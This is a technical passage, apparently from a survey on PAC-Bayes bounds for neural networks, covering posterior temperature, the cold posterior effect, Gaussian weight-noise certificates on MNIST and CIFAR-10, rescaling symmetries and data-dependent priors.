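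Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, which means setting β = ηn. For each candidate η, their SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order, predicts each label from the examples before it, and adds up the expected log loss of a *single* predictor drawn from the posterior. It keeps the η with the smallest total. Using the log loss of the *averaged* prediction instead, as the evidence does, tends to give an η close to 1 and doesn't fix the problem. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4, or β ≈ 40, and predicted well.

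This experiment on artificial data shows that β = n can be too cold even when the correct curve is in the model. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures.

### Noisy labels in classification

For two-class problems with noisy labels, Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, worked out exactly how much harm a badly chosen temperature can do. They studied the posterior that minimises

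n·H(R̂(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖P)

where R̂ is the error rate and H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. The first term is roughly the number of nats needed to record which training labels the predictor gets wrong. A larger λ keeps the posterior closer to the prior.

The minimiser is a Gibbs posterior. A small change in the error rate q changes H by ln((1 − q)/q) times that amount, so the inverse temperature is

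β = (n/λ) · ln((1 − q)/q), with q = R̂(Q)

If λ = 1 and the training error is 10 per cent, β is 2.2n. Each further mistake then divides a predictor's weight by nine, as Bayes' rule does when 10 per cent of labels are flipped. Zhu and colleagues proved that λ = 1 always gives the Bayesian posterior for a label-noise model whose noise rate maximises the evidence. The formula also creates a feedback, because β rises as training error falls. At a training error of 1 per cent, λ = 1 gives β = 4.6n.

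To see how this posterior overfits, suppose one predictor has a population error of 10 per cent and a prior probability of one tenth. Recording its training mistakes takes H(0.1) = 0.325 nats per example. Suppose there are also infinitely many predictors with a population error of 25 per cent, which make their mistakes independently. Each has a probability of 0.75ⁿ of fitting all n training labels by luck, so about one in e^{0.288n} does. If the prior falls off slowly along the list, selecting one that fits takes about 0.288 nats of KL per example. Because this is less than 0.325, for large n the posterior moves to that predictor, and the posterior's population error goes to 25 per cent instead of 10.

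The same calculation works for any population error below 1 − e^{−0.325}, or 0.278. Zhu and colleagues proved that this is the worst possible limit for λ = 1 and derived the corresponding limits for every other λ. When the best predictor has 10 per cent error, their formulas give these values.

| λ | β/n at 10% training error | Worst population error as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.478 |
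| 1 | 2.2 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.110 |

To guarantee that the worst case comes down to 0.1, λ has to grow with n, but more slowly than n/ln n. This means β has to grow faster than ln n but more slowly than n, provided the training error stays away from 0 and one half. The fastest guaranteed convergence comes from a λ of about √n, which makes β proportional to √n too, apart from logarithmic factors. If λ grows faster than n, the posterior hardly moves from the prior and underfits.

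These limits describe the worst combination of prior and data, and a real network may be far from it. The Bernstein condition from the discussion of β's scale is one reason β = cn can still work. A small enough c may be safe for a given problem, though no single c is safe for all problems. Zhu and colleagues showed that a more thorough Bayesian treatment, which averages over the noise rate instead of picking one value, has the same lower limits on the worst case. They could not prove matching upper limits for that version.

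### The cold posterior effect

Experiments with neural networks suggested the opposite. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled networks from the posterior with a form of Langevin dynamics and averaged their predictions. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T = 1 is Bayes' rule and T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior. On CIFAR-10, the average at T = 1 did worse than a single network trained by SGD. It improved markedly below T = 0.1 and was still better than SGD at T = 0.0001. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best T was between about 0.01 and 0.2, so β was between about 5n and 100n.

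Their version of tempering changes the prior as well as β. Raising a Gaussian prior with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance Tσ². At T = 0.01, β is 100n and the prior's standard deviation is a tenth of its original value. The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound would have to use this narrower prior.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether poor sampling caused the cold posterior effect. On small networks with artificial data, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method, and T = 1 was best, as it should be when the data come from the model and the prior. Changing the minibatch size on the real data did not remove the effect. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

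Image training often uses data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the images. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, and the cold posterior effect disappeared on CIFAR-10. They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 processors, which took as much computation on CIFAR-10 as 60 million passes of ordinary training. Without augmentation, the Bayesian average at T = 1 beat SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried.

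Augmentation makes a larger β plausible because augmented copies add information, but the likelihood counts each image only once. If K copies were as informative as K new images, the right β would be Kn. They are less informative because they all come from the same image, but nobody knows exactly how much less. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) examines how to account for augmentation in the likelihood. Later papers report that the cold posterior effect persisted after this correction, so augmentation isn't the whole explanation.

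**Curated labels.** *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), by Laurence Aitchison, starts from the fact that creators of image datasets often discard ambiguous images. If a dataset contains only images on which S independent labellers agreed, the probability of each label is proportional to p(y|x, w)^S, which corresponds to β = Sn. For example, if each labeller would call an image a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog otherwise, and five of them agree, the label is "cat" with probability 0.999. A model that ignores the filtering greatly overestimates the noise in the labels.

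Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this theory in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or SVHN without augmentation, although both datasets are curated. They then used trained networks as labellers and kept only the images on which all the networks agreed. The effect appeared when they filtered both the training and test sets this way, but not when they filtered only the training set. So curation can produce the effect, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause on these benchmarks.

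**Poor priors.** The prior matters most when there are few examples, because only the log-likelihood grows with the number of examples. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation. The fewer images they used, the more a cold posterior helped. Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature for every subset size, so this result favours the explanation based on poor priors. They saw the same pattern on a toy problem where a straight line separates the classes best. The cold posterior gave a simpler boundary there than the Bayesian posterior did.

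Wenzel and colleagues had already noticed that networks drawn from their prior tend to predict the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and Izmailov and colleagues got good results at T = 1 with similar Gaussian priors. Noci and colleagues suggest how poor priors might reconcile these findings with those of Grünwald and van Ommen. If the prior favours simple predictors, a smaller β gives it more influence and reduces overfitting, while if it favours needlessly complicated ones, a larger β reduces its influence.

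A Bayesian posterior can underfit the training data, for instance because the model assumes too much noise. In regression, the log loss of a Gaussian model is (y − f(x))²/2σ² plus a constant. If the assumed variance σ² is four times too large, β = 4n gives exactly the posterior that the correct variance would give at β = n. Noci and colleagues cite Adlam, Snoek and Smith, who found a cold posterior effect of this type in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, so the effect can occur without poor sampling.

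*If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect*, a paper cited by *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), makes the general claim in its title. The claim is consistent with the formula for how the mean training loss responds to β, since a colder posterior improves the fit only if the networks in the posterior still differ in training loss. But finding that a posterior underfits doesn't identify whether the likelihood, the prior or the sampling is the cause.

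### The latest evidence

Careful sampling takes too much compute for most people who use Bayesian neural networks, and the approximations they use instead seem to produce a cold posterior effect of their own. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared several approximations on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, using four types of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷.

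Replacing a Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one made almost no difference, but the choice of approximation mattered a great deal. The effect was strong for mean-field methods, which give each weight its own independent Gaussian, and weak for methods that train a set of networks and push them apart. The mean-field methods also had the worst results, even at their best temperatures. One likely reason is that independent Gaussians can make the predictions vary too much, as Odgers and other colleagues had shown earlier in 2026, and cooling partly corrects this.

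This does not rule out the prior as the cause. Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, and all four priors treated the weights as independent. They also tried no temperature above 1, so they could not have detected a case where a warmer posterior is better. The effect also appears outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), colder posteriors did better on four simple video games in Bayesian Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions by trial and error.

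The experiments support Noci and colleagues' view that the cold posterior effect has several causes. Augmentation explains much of the original CIFAR-10 result. A poor prior is the best explanation for the results on small datasets, and the approximation itself explains much of the effect in mean-field methods.

### Why bounds and test sets favour different temperatures

A β that works well on test data may still give a poor bound. In linear regression with d weights and a very broad prior, the expected population loss keeps falling as β grows, because the noise adds only about d/(2β) to it. But the posterior also keeps narrowing, which contributes a (d/2) ln β term to the KL, so a KL-based bound eventually becomes vacuous. Harel and colleagues' bounds on MNIST diverged from the test errors in a similar way.

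The bound must also hold for random labels, whereas a test set measures only performance on the actual problem. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) derives a bound for linearised networks that is a simple function of the temperature, and uses it to study this trade-off and its implications for cold posteriors.

PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian experiments also evaluate different predictors. The bounds usually limit the average loss of a single network drawn from the posterior, whereas the experiments average the networks' predictions before computing the loss. If two equally likely networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average log loss is 1.20, but the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of only 0.69. Disagreement among networks can therefore improve the test result without improving the bound. By itself, this favours a warmer posterior for averaged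 predictions, so it can't explain the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues describe an analysis by Andrés Masegosa that tightens the bound for averaged predictions. Minimising this tighter bound explicitly encourages disagreement among networks.

The best temperature also depends on the metric. In Izmailov and colleagues' IMDB experiment, accuracy and log-likelihood were best at T = 1, but slightly colder posteriors gave better-calibrated probabilities.

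Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on validation data to get good predictions. This choice loosens the error guarantee only slightly. With 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the union bound adds 2.4 percentage points to the validation error of the best of 20 temperatures, compared with 1.7 points for a single temperature fixed in advance.

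## Computing bounds with Gaussian noise on the weights

We can't compute the Gibbs posterior of a real network exactly, so a bound for it depends on how well a sampler approximates it. The usual alternative is to pick a family of distributions whose KL divergence from the prior has a formula, and search it for the distribution that gives the smallest bound. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so a poor search makes the bound looser but not invalid.

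### From a trained network to a bound

Dziugaite and Roy used Gaussians with a separate variance for each weight. After ordinary SGD training, they adjusted the means and variances to reduce the bound.

The prior gives every weight the same variance σ² and is centred at the random initial weights w₀, which is allowed because w₀ does not depend on the data. Centring the prior at w₀ gave much better bounds than centring it at zero. In a network with 471,000 weights, the initial weights have a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the prior has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a posterior centred at w₀ has a KL of about 117,000 nats before any training. If the prior is centred at w₀, only the distance the weights move during training counts toward this part of the KL.

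The posterior has mean w and variance sᵢ for weight i, so

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ² + ½ Σᵢ [ sᵢ/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/sᵢ) ]

A weight that hardly affects the predictions can keep its initial mean and the prior's variance, in which case it adds nothing to the KL. In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana looked for such weights in networks with two hidden units by testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose noticeably. Dziugaite and Roy explain that this test fails in large networks, where a single weight often has a negligible effect even if it belongs to a group that matters. They therefore adjusted all the variances together by gradient descent.

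They minimised the square-root bound, but replaced the error rate with the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^{−yf}), where y is the label (1 or −1) and f is the network's output. The error rate has zero gradient almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions. The logistic loss is smooth and never smaller than the 0–1 loss. At each of 200,000 steps, they drew one random perturbation, computed the loss of the perturbed network, and used its gradient to update the means and variances.

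The prior has to be fixed in advance, but the search also adjusts its variance σ². A union bound over the values σ² = 0.1·e^{−j/100}, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, allows this. Value j gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), so the total is δ. The search started at σ² = e⁻⁶, or j ≈ 370, where the union bound adds 12 nats to the KL term. Neighbouring values differ by only 1 per cent, so rounding σ² to an allowed value at the end loosens the bound very little.

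The last step is to estimate the training error of the posterior, which is an average over infinitely many networks. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from the posterior and averaged their training errors. A Chernoff bound with failure probability δ′ = 0.01 limits how far this estimate can be from the true average. At a training error of 0.028, this correction adds about 0.0014. The PAC-Bayes bound has failure probability δ = 0.025, so the final result holds with probability at least 0.965.

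### Results for two-class MNIST

After SGD training on the 55,000 images, the networks had test errors of 1.3 to 1.8 per cent. The table gives the results for the noisy networks drawn from the posterior.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
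| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | vacuous |

We can reproduce the first bound by hand. Dziugaite and Roy used an older version of the binary-kl bound, with ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ) and n − 1 in place of n. The ln(n/δ) term is 15 nats and the choice of σ² adds about 12, so the right side of the inequality is

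B = (5,144 + 27) / 54,999 = 0.094

Since kl(0.028‖0.161) = 0.094, the bound is 0.161. For the same posterior, the square-root form gives 0.028 + √(0.094/2) = 0.245, which is more than eight percentage points higher.

The bound is still nearly five times the test error. The KL is only about 0.01 nats per weight, but it would have to fall from 5,144 to about 300 nats to bring the bound down to 0.05. A Chernoff bound computed from 10,000 test images is much tighter, adding only about half a percentage point to the test error of the SGD networks.

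For random labels, B is 3.66, so √(B/2) is 1.352, the figure that Dziugaite and Roy report. Adding the training error makes the square-root bound 1.46. The binary-kl form can't exceed 1, but it gives 0.989, which is much worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

The random-label run also shows that the search can fail badly. If the posterior had stayed at the prior, the training error would have been about 0.5, the KL zero and the bound about 0.52. Dziugaite and Roy note that the search should ideally have moved towards the prior. It instead kept most of the memorised labels. The lookup table from the section on Gibbs posteriors reaches the same training error of 0.112 with a KL of about 18,800 nats, less than a tenth of the Gaussian posterior's. The bounds for the true labels may also be larger than the best bounds possible with Gaussian posteriors of this form.

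Dziugaite and Roy wanted to know whether SGD finds solutions surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones. With true labels, the original SGD network was closer to the centre of the posterior, measured in posterior standard deviations, than any of 10,000 random draws. This test is lenient because in 471,000 dimensions nearly every draw has a root-mean-square distance of almost exactly one standard deviation per weight, so the SGD network could be almost that far away and still pass. The low training error of the noisy networks is better evidence, since it shows directly that a region of substantial volume contains good classifiers.

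### Better training objectives

In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues trained networks directly on a bound, without an initial SGD phase. They used 60,000 MNIST images from all ten classes. Their loss was the cross-entropy. To keep it between 0 and 1, they replaced any predicted probability below 0.00001 with 0.00001 and divided the loss by ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5.

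They compared four objectives. One was the square-root bound, and another was the bound due to Thiemann and others, with its parameter λ adjusted during training. The third was a "quadratic" bound, which they derived by solving the refined Pinsker inequality exactly:

R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + B/2) + √(B/2) )²

The fourth objective, from earlier research on Bayesian networks, was the training loss plus η·KL/n, with η no larger than 0.1. This objective is not a bound, but the final certificate is valid because it was computed with the binary-kl form in every case. The results below are for a fully connected network with 600 units per hidden layer and a prior centred at the random initial weights.

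| Objective | KL per example | Training error | Test error | Test error of the mean network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.316 |
| Thiemann | 0.186 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.328 |
| Square-root | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.085 | 0.330 |
| Small KL weight | 0.686 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.552 |

The network with the smallest certificate had three times the test error of the one trained with the small KL weight. Ordinary training gave a still lower test error of 0.015. Training for the best guarantee therefore gives a much worse classifier. The same was true of a convolutional network. Its smallest certificate was 0.217, with a test error of 0.051, compared with a test error of 0.009 after ordinary training.

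Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best certificate. This requires only a small correction, because the bound already holds for every posterior and only the choice of prior has to be accounted for. They tried seven prior standard deviations, and a union bound over them adds about 2 nats.

Several later improvements concern the objective. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved a tighter explicit form of the binary-kl bound:

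R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B + √(2R̂(Q)·B)

The explicit form in the section on the proof has 2B in place of B. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, that form gives 0.289, and the new form with B gives 0.195. The quadratic bound gives 0.241, and exact inversion gives 0.161.

They also showed how to train on the binary-kl bound without any explicit form. Although the bound has no formula, its gradient does. If p is the training error and q the resulting bound, the gradient weighs the training error against the KL as a Gibbs posterior does with

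β = n · ln[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ]

For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, β is 1.9n. The square-root bound has β = 0.87n at the same point, so it penalises each nat of KL divergence more than twice as heavily.

The surrogate loss also distorts this trade-off between fit and KL divergence. In the quadratic run above, the training error was 3.4 times the scaled cross-entropy. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the two were roughly proportional during training, so an objective that contains only the scaled cross-entropy gives too little weight to improving the fit. They multiplied the loss by a running estimate of the ratio. On MNIST, with the same type of network as in the table, this lowered the certificate from 0.356 to 0.325 for the binary-kl objective and from 0.425 to 0.345 for the quadratic one.

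With the weight on the KL also tuned, the quadratic, explicit and binary-kl objectives all reached 0.315, almost the same as the 0.316 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had found by trying many settings. This makes sense because each objective trades off training loss against KL, and the right weight makes them equivalent near a good solution. A better objective therefore reduces the tuning needed without improving the best available Gaussian.

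The lower figure of 0.247 from Maurer and colleagues relies on their calibration, so it is not a certificate. Priors trained on part of the data give far smaller certificates, 0.028 for the network in the table. The next section examines what those figures mean.

CIFAR-10 is much harder for this method. The best bound García-Pérez and colleagues obtained was 0.738, for a four-layer convolutional network with only 9,946 parameters; random guessing has an error of 0.9. The noisy network misclassified about 59 per cent of the training images, so most of the bound is training error that resulted from keeping the KL low. For larger and deeper networks, the search returned the prior itself, with a KL of zero and a vacuous bound.

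Part of this failure comes from the search, which can miss a useful posterior in the family. For a five-layer network with 12,266 parameters, optimizing either explicit objective returned the prior, but following the binary-kl gradient led to a posterior with a certificate of 0.756.

García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the remaining looseness to the KL term, which they say grows with the dimension of the weight space. They think PAC-Bayes in its current state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works so well. However, the number of parameters had less effect in these experiments than their explanation suggests. A four-layer network with 32 times as many parameters had a certificate of 0.758, only two points higher. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the KL was about 50% higher for a network seven times as large as the smallest one.

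### What independent Gaussians add

Giving each weight its own independent noise keeps the KL easy to compute, but makes it larger than necessary when weights can compensate for one another. Suppose a network's loss depends only on the sum of two weights. Each weight has prior variance 1, and the Gibbs factor is exp(−50(w₁ + w₂ − c)²) for some constant c. The Gibbs posterior narrows the distribution of the sum but leaves the distribution of the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged from the prior.

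An independent Gaussian can't do this. The only way for it to narrow the sum is to narrow both weights, which also narrows their difference, although the data contain no information about it. The best independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1/101. The section on Gibbs posteriors showed that using a posterior Q instead of G raises the objective by KL(Q‖G)/β, and here

KL(Q‖G) = ½ [ 2 ln 101 − ln 201 ] ≈ 2.0 nats

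If ten weights share a single constraint of this kind, the loss is about 20 nats. A network with a few hundred such groups would lose several thousand nats, as much as the entire KL of Dziugaite and Roy's first network. They anticipated this problem and suggested learning the correlations within small groups of weights that depend strongly on each other.

On real images, the Gibbs posteriors that Ujváry and colleagues sampled gave bounds 5.6 percentage points below the Gaussian ones on the odd–even task and 3 points below on ten-class MNIST. With ten-class images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, the bound was 0.238 for the Gaussian posterior and 0.186 for the Gibbs posterior. With full-size images but half as many of them, the two bounds differed by half a point.

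These figures include an allowance for the limited number of sampled networks. Ujváry and colleagues kept only 1,000 to 3,000 nearly uncorrelated draws, compared with the 150,000 in the Gaussian experiments above. The allowance doesn't explain the gap, though. Without it, the measured training error and KL for the odd–even task give binary-kl bounds of 0.145 for the Gaussian and 0.092 for the Gibbs posterior.

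Part of the gap remains without the area formula used to estimate the KL. Their most cautious method assumes only that the sampled distribution is not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the fitted Gaussian is. The sampled distribution's KL from the prior is then at most the Gaussian's KL plus n times the Gaussian's training loss. Even with this loose limit, the sampled distribution improved the bound by 4.6 points on the odd–even task, 4.6 on the reduced images and 1.9 on the full ten-class task.

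More seriously, their search may not have found the best Gaussian to compare with the Gibbs posterior. On the odd–even task, the Gaussian bound was 0.160 with 30,000 images and 0.164 with 60,000. It should have fallen, because doubling n while keeping the same Gaussian halves the KL per example. Poor optimisation therefore probably explains some of the measured gap, but the experiments don't show how much.

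Ujváry and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that Gaussian approximations hardly loosen PAC-Bayes bounds. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin had supported that view by proving that the best Gaussian approximation concentrates on good predictors at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior. Their proof covers linear classifiers, and an equal rate still allows a large difference at any given sample size. For the small networks in these experiments, the Gaussian family and the search together add up to five or six points, which is too little to account for the gap between a certificate of 0.316 and a test error of 0.092.

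### Different weights, same function

The KL divergence between two weight distributions can be large even when networks drawn from them compute nearly the same functions. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit computes w₂·max(w₁x, 0). If we multiply w₁ by 10 and divide w₂ by 10, the output stays the same for every input x.

Let the prior be a standard Gaussian for both weights, and let the posterior have means w₁ = w₂ = 1 and standard deviations of 1. The KL is 1 nat. Rescaling the posterior by 10 changes the mean and standard deviation to 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂, which raises the KL to 99 nats. Rescaling the original posterior by 100 instead gives a KL of about 10,000 nats. The risks are identical in all three cases, so the difference in the bounds does not reflect a difference in generalisation.

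A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't need the distribution of the weights at all. Let Q_f and P_f be the distributions over functions that we get by drawing weights from Q and P and looking only at the function the network computes. The training error and the population error depend only on the function, so the four-step proof works unchanged with Q_f and P_f. The two divergences are related by the chain rule:

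KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_f‖P_f) + E_{f∼Q_f}[ KL( Q(w|f) ‖ P(w|f) ) ]

The last term measures how much Q and P differ in how they spread probability over weights that compute the same function. It is never negative, so KL(Q_f‖P_f) ≤ KL(Q‖P). This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same map to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

Reordering the hidden units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged. A network with one layer of 600 hidden units has 600! orderings. Dziugaite and Roy showed that if the prior treats all orderings alike, spreading the posterior over them reduces the KL by at most the logarithm of the number of orderings, which is 3,242 nats here. That would be a large reduction relative to a KL of 5,144. But a prior centred at the random initial weights already favours the ordering SGD starts from, so using this symmetry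 would probably improve their bound only slightly. Using it with a prior centred at zero would require averaging over all the orderings, which they considered intractable.

Rescaling is easier to handle. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, choose a positive factor λ for each hidden unit, multiply its incoming weights and bias by λ, and divide its outgoing weights by λ. They can choose the factors after seeing the data because the bound covers all posteriors, including the rescaled one, which has the same training error as the original.

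With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance σ², the KL depends on one unit's factor as

(λ²C + A/λ²)/2σ² − (k_in − k_out) ln λ + a constant

Here C and A are the expected sums of squares of the incoming and outgoing weights, and k_in and k_out are the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. If k_in = k_out, the best factor makes the two sums equal. The expression is strictly convex in ln λ, and Rouchouse and colleagues proved that it is also strictly convex in the logarithms of all the units' factors together. So there is a single best set of factors, and updating one unit at a time converges to it.

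The experiments used fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 5.2 million. The KL typically fell by about three quarters and the bound by about half, which brought some bounds below 1.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. In the MNIST experiments, every weight had a standard deviation of 1 under the prior and 0.03 under the posterior, a difference that adds 3 nats per weight. Consider a hidden unit with 784 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, and suppose C = 2. Its weights add about 2,660 nats. Multiplying the incoming weights by 18 widens their noise, bringing it closer to the prior's, and narrows the noise on the outgoing weights, which are far fewer. The total falls by about 1,650 nats.

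Rescaling can reduce the bound less when the posterior's variances are learned. Rescaling a Gaussian with independent weights gives another Gaussian with independent weights and the same training error. Dziugaite and Roy's search also covers the rescaled Gaussian, so if the search reached the true minimum, no rescaling could reduce the bound further. Rescaling is therefore most useful as a quick way to improve a posterior that is not fully optimised.

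Removing the rescaling symmetry completely could lower the KL further, even for an optimised posterior. One way is to describe a network by the signs of its weights and the product of the weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling leaves unchanged. The KL between the resulting distributions is never larger than the lowest KL that rescaling can reach. But a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and the products for paths that share a weight are not independent, so Rouchouse and colleagues conclude that computing this KL exactly is impractical beyond toy cases.

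## Where the prior comes from and how much work it does

Better objectives and posteriors lowered the MNIST certificates by a few percentage points, but a better prior can lower them tenfold. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got a certificate of 0.316 with a prior centred at the random initial weights, and 0.028 for the same architecture with a prior trained on half the images.

A prior is legitimate if it doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound. It may depend on the architecture, on other data, or even on the unknown distribution that the examples come from. For a given learning rule, the prior with the smallest expected KL is the average posterior over training sets, P* = E_S[Q_S], because

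E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q_S‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P)

The first term on the right measures how much the posterior varies from one training set to another, and no fixed prior can reduce it. The second measures how far the chosen prior is from the average posterior. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calls P* the oracle prior because computing it requires knowing the data distribution.

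A prior centred at random initial weights contains no information about the labels. In experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the fully connected network at the prior's centre misclassified 88 per cent of the MNIST test images and the convolutional one 95 per cent, about as many as guessing would. Everything the network learns then adds to the KL, which was about 8,300 nats for the fully connected network.

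### Splitting the data

The most common remedy is to train the prior on part of the data.

1. Divide the n training examples into a first part of m examples and a second part of n − m.
2. Train a network on the first part and centre the prior at its weights.
3. Train the posterior on all n examples, usually starting from the prior.
4. Compute the training error on the second part only, and use n − m in place of n in the bound.

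Conditioning on the first part fixes the prior and leaves the examples in the second part independent, so the proof works as before. The posterior can use all the data because the bound holds for every posterior. Rivasplata and colleagues trace the method to work by Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor in 2007.

The drawback is that the bound divides the KL by a smaller number. Using half the data for the prior pays off only if it cuts the KL by more than half, and using 70 per cent pays off only if the KL falls below 30 per cent of its original value. (This ignores the small δ term, and any difference between the training errors on the two parts.)

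Dziugaite and colleagues showed that splitting can beat even the oracle prior. In their example, a linear classifier goes through the data once, with a step size of 1/t for example t, and then adds Gaussian noise to its weights. The inputs have a few informative coordinates and D coordinates of pure noise. Most of the noise that the weights pick up comes from the first few examples, where the steps are largest. No fixed prior can predict that noise, but a prior that has seen those examples can. With the best possible prior, the expected KL is

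(D/2) ln(1 + s·Σ 1/t²)

where the sum runs over the examples the prior has not seen, and s is the noise variance of one example divided by the variance of the noise added at the end. With 100 examples, D = 1,000 and s = 0.064, the expected KL is 50 nats for the oracle prior and 1 nat for a prior that has seen the first 24 examples. At zero training error and δ = 0.05, these values give binary-kl bounds of 0.43 and 0.09. The linear bound that Dziugaite and colleagues analyse is vacuous in the first case.

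SGD on real networks behaves somewhat like this example. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on a first fraction of it, with the same initial weights and the same order of examples at the start. The second network's weights were closer to the first's when the fraction was larger. They also replaced the missing examples with fresh ones from the same distribution, to approximate the best possible prior. Once the prior was trained on 40 per cent of the training data, the fresh examples no longer brought it closer to the first network's final weights.

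### What splitting gives on images

The table compares priors with and without training data on MNIST. The first two rows are from Dziugaite and colleagues and the others from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

| Network | Data used for the prior | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | 0.116 | 0.303 |
| Fully connected | 70% | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Fully connected | none | 0.092 | 0.316 |
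| Fully connected | 50% | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Convolutional | none | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | 50% | 0.010 | 0.016 |

A trained prior improves the classifiers as well as the guarantees, because it largely removes the conflict between fitting the data and keeping the KL low. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues got a bound of about 0.23 for a 20-layer network with an error of about 0.20, whereas the small networks in the previous section had certificates above 0.7. Ordinary training of the same 20-layer network gave an error of about 0.16.

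Those posteriors were trained to minimise a bound. When Dziugaite and colleagues instead centred the posterior at weights found by ordinary SGD, their best MNIST bound was 11 per cent. The bound became looser the longer they trained the network, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways the prior can't predict.

The certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report for trained priors are slightly too small. The binary-kl formula reproduces them only if the sample size is set to 60,000, but 30,000 examples remain after the split. With 30,000, the published training errors and KL values give a certificate of at least 0.0285 instead of 0.0279 for the fully connected network, and about 0.0162 instead of 0.0155 for the convolutional one. The improvement over the random prior is still roughly tenfold.

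In these runs, the posterior hardly differs from the prior. For the fully connected network, the KL was 0.001 nats per example, or at most 60 nats in total. The posterior mean is therefore at most √120, or about 11, prior standard deviations from the prior mean, measured across all 838,000 weights together. A random draw from the prior is typically about 915 standard deviations from that mean.

### Priors that use all the data

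Splitting the data means that some examples aren't used to choose the prior. The alternative is to let the prior depend on every example, but only weakly. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) does this with differential privacy, a condition from research on data protection. A random method of choosing the prior is ε-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

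Suppose that a bound with an independent prior fails with probability δ′. Earlier results on privacy imply that with a private prior P_S it fails with probability at most e^k·δ′ + δ/2, where k = nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(4/δ)/2). Setting δ′ = e^{−k}δ/2 brings the total down to δ. Since the bound contains ln(1/δ′), this adds k to the KL:

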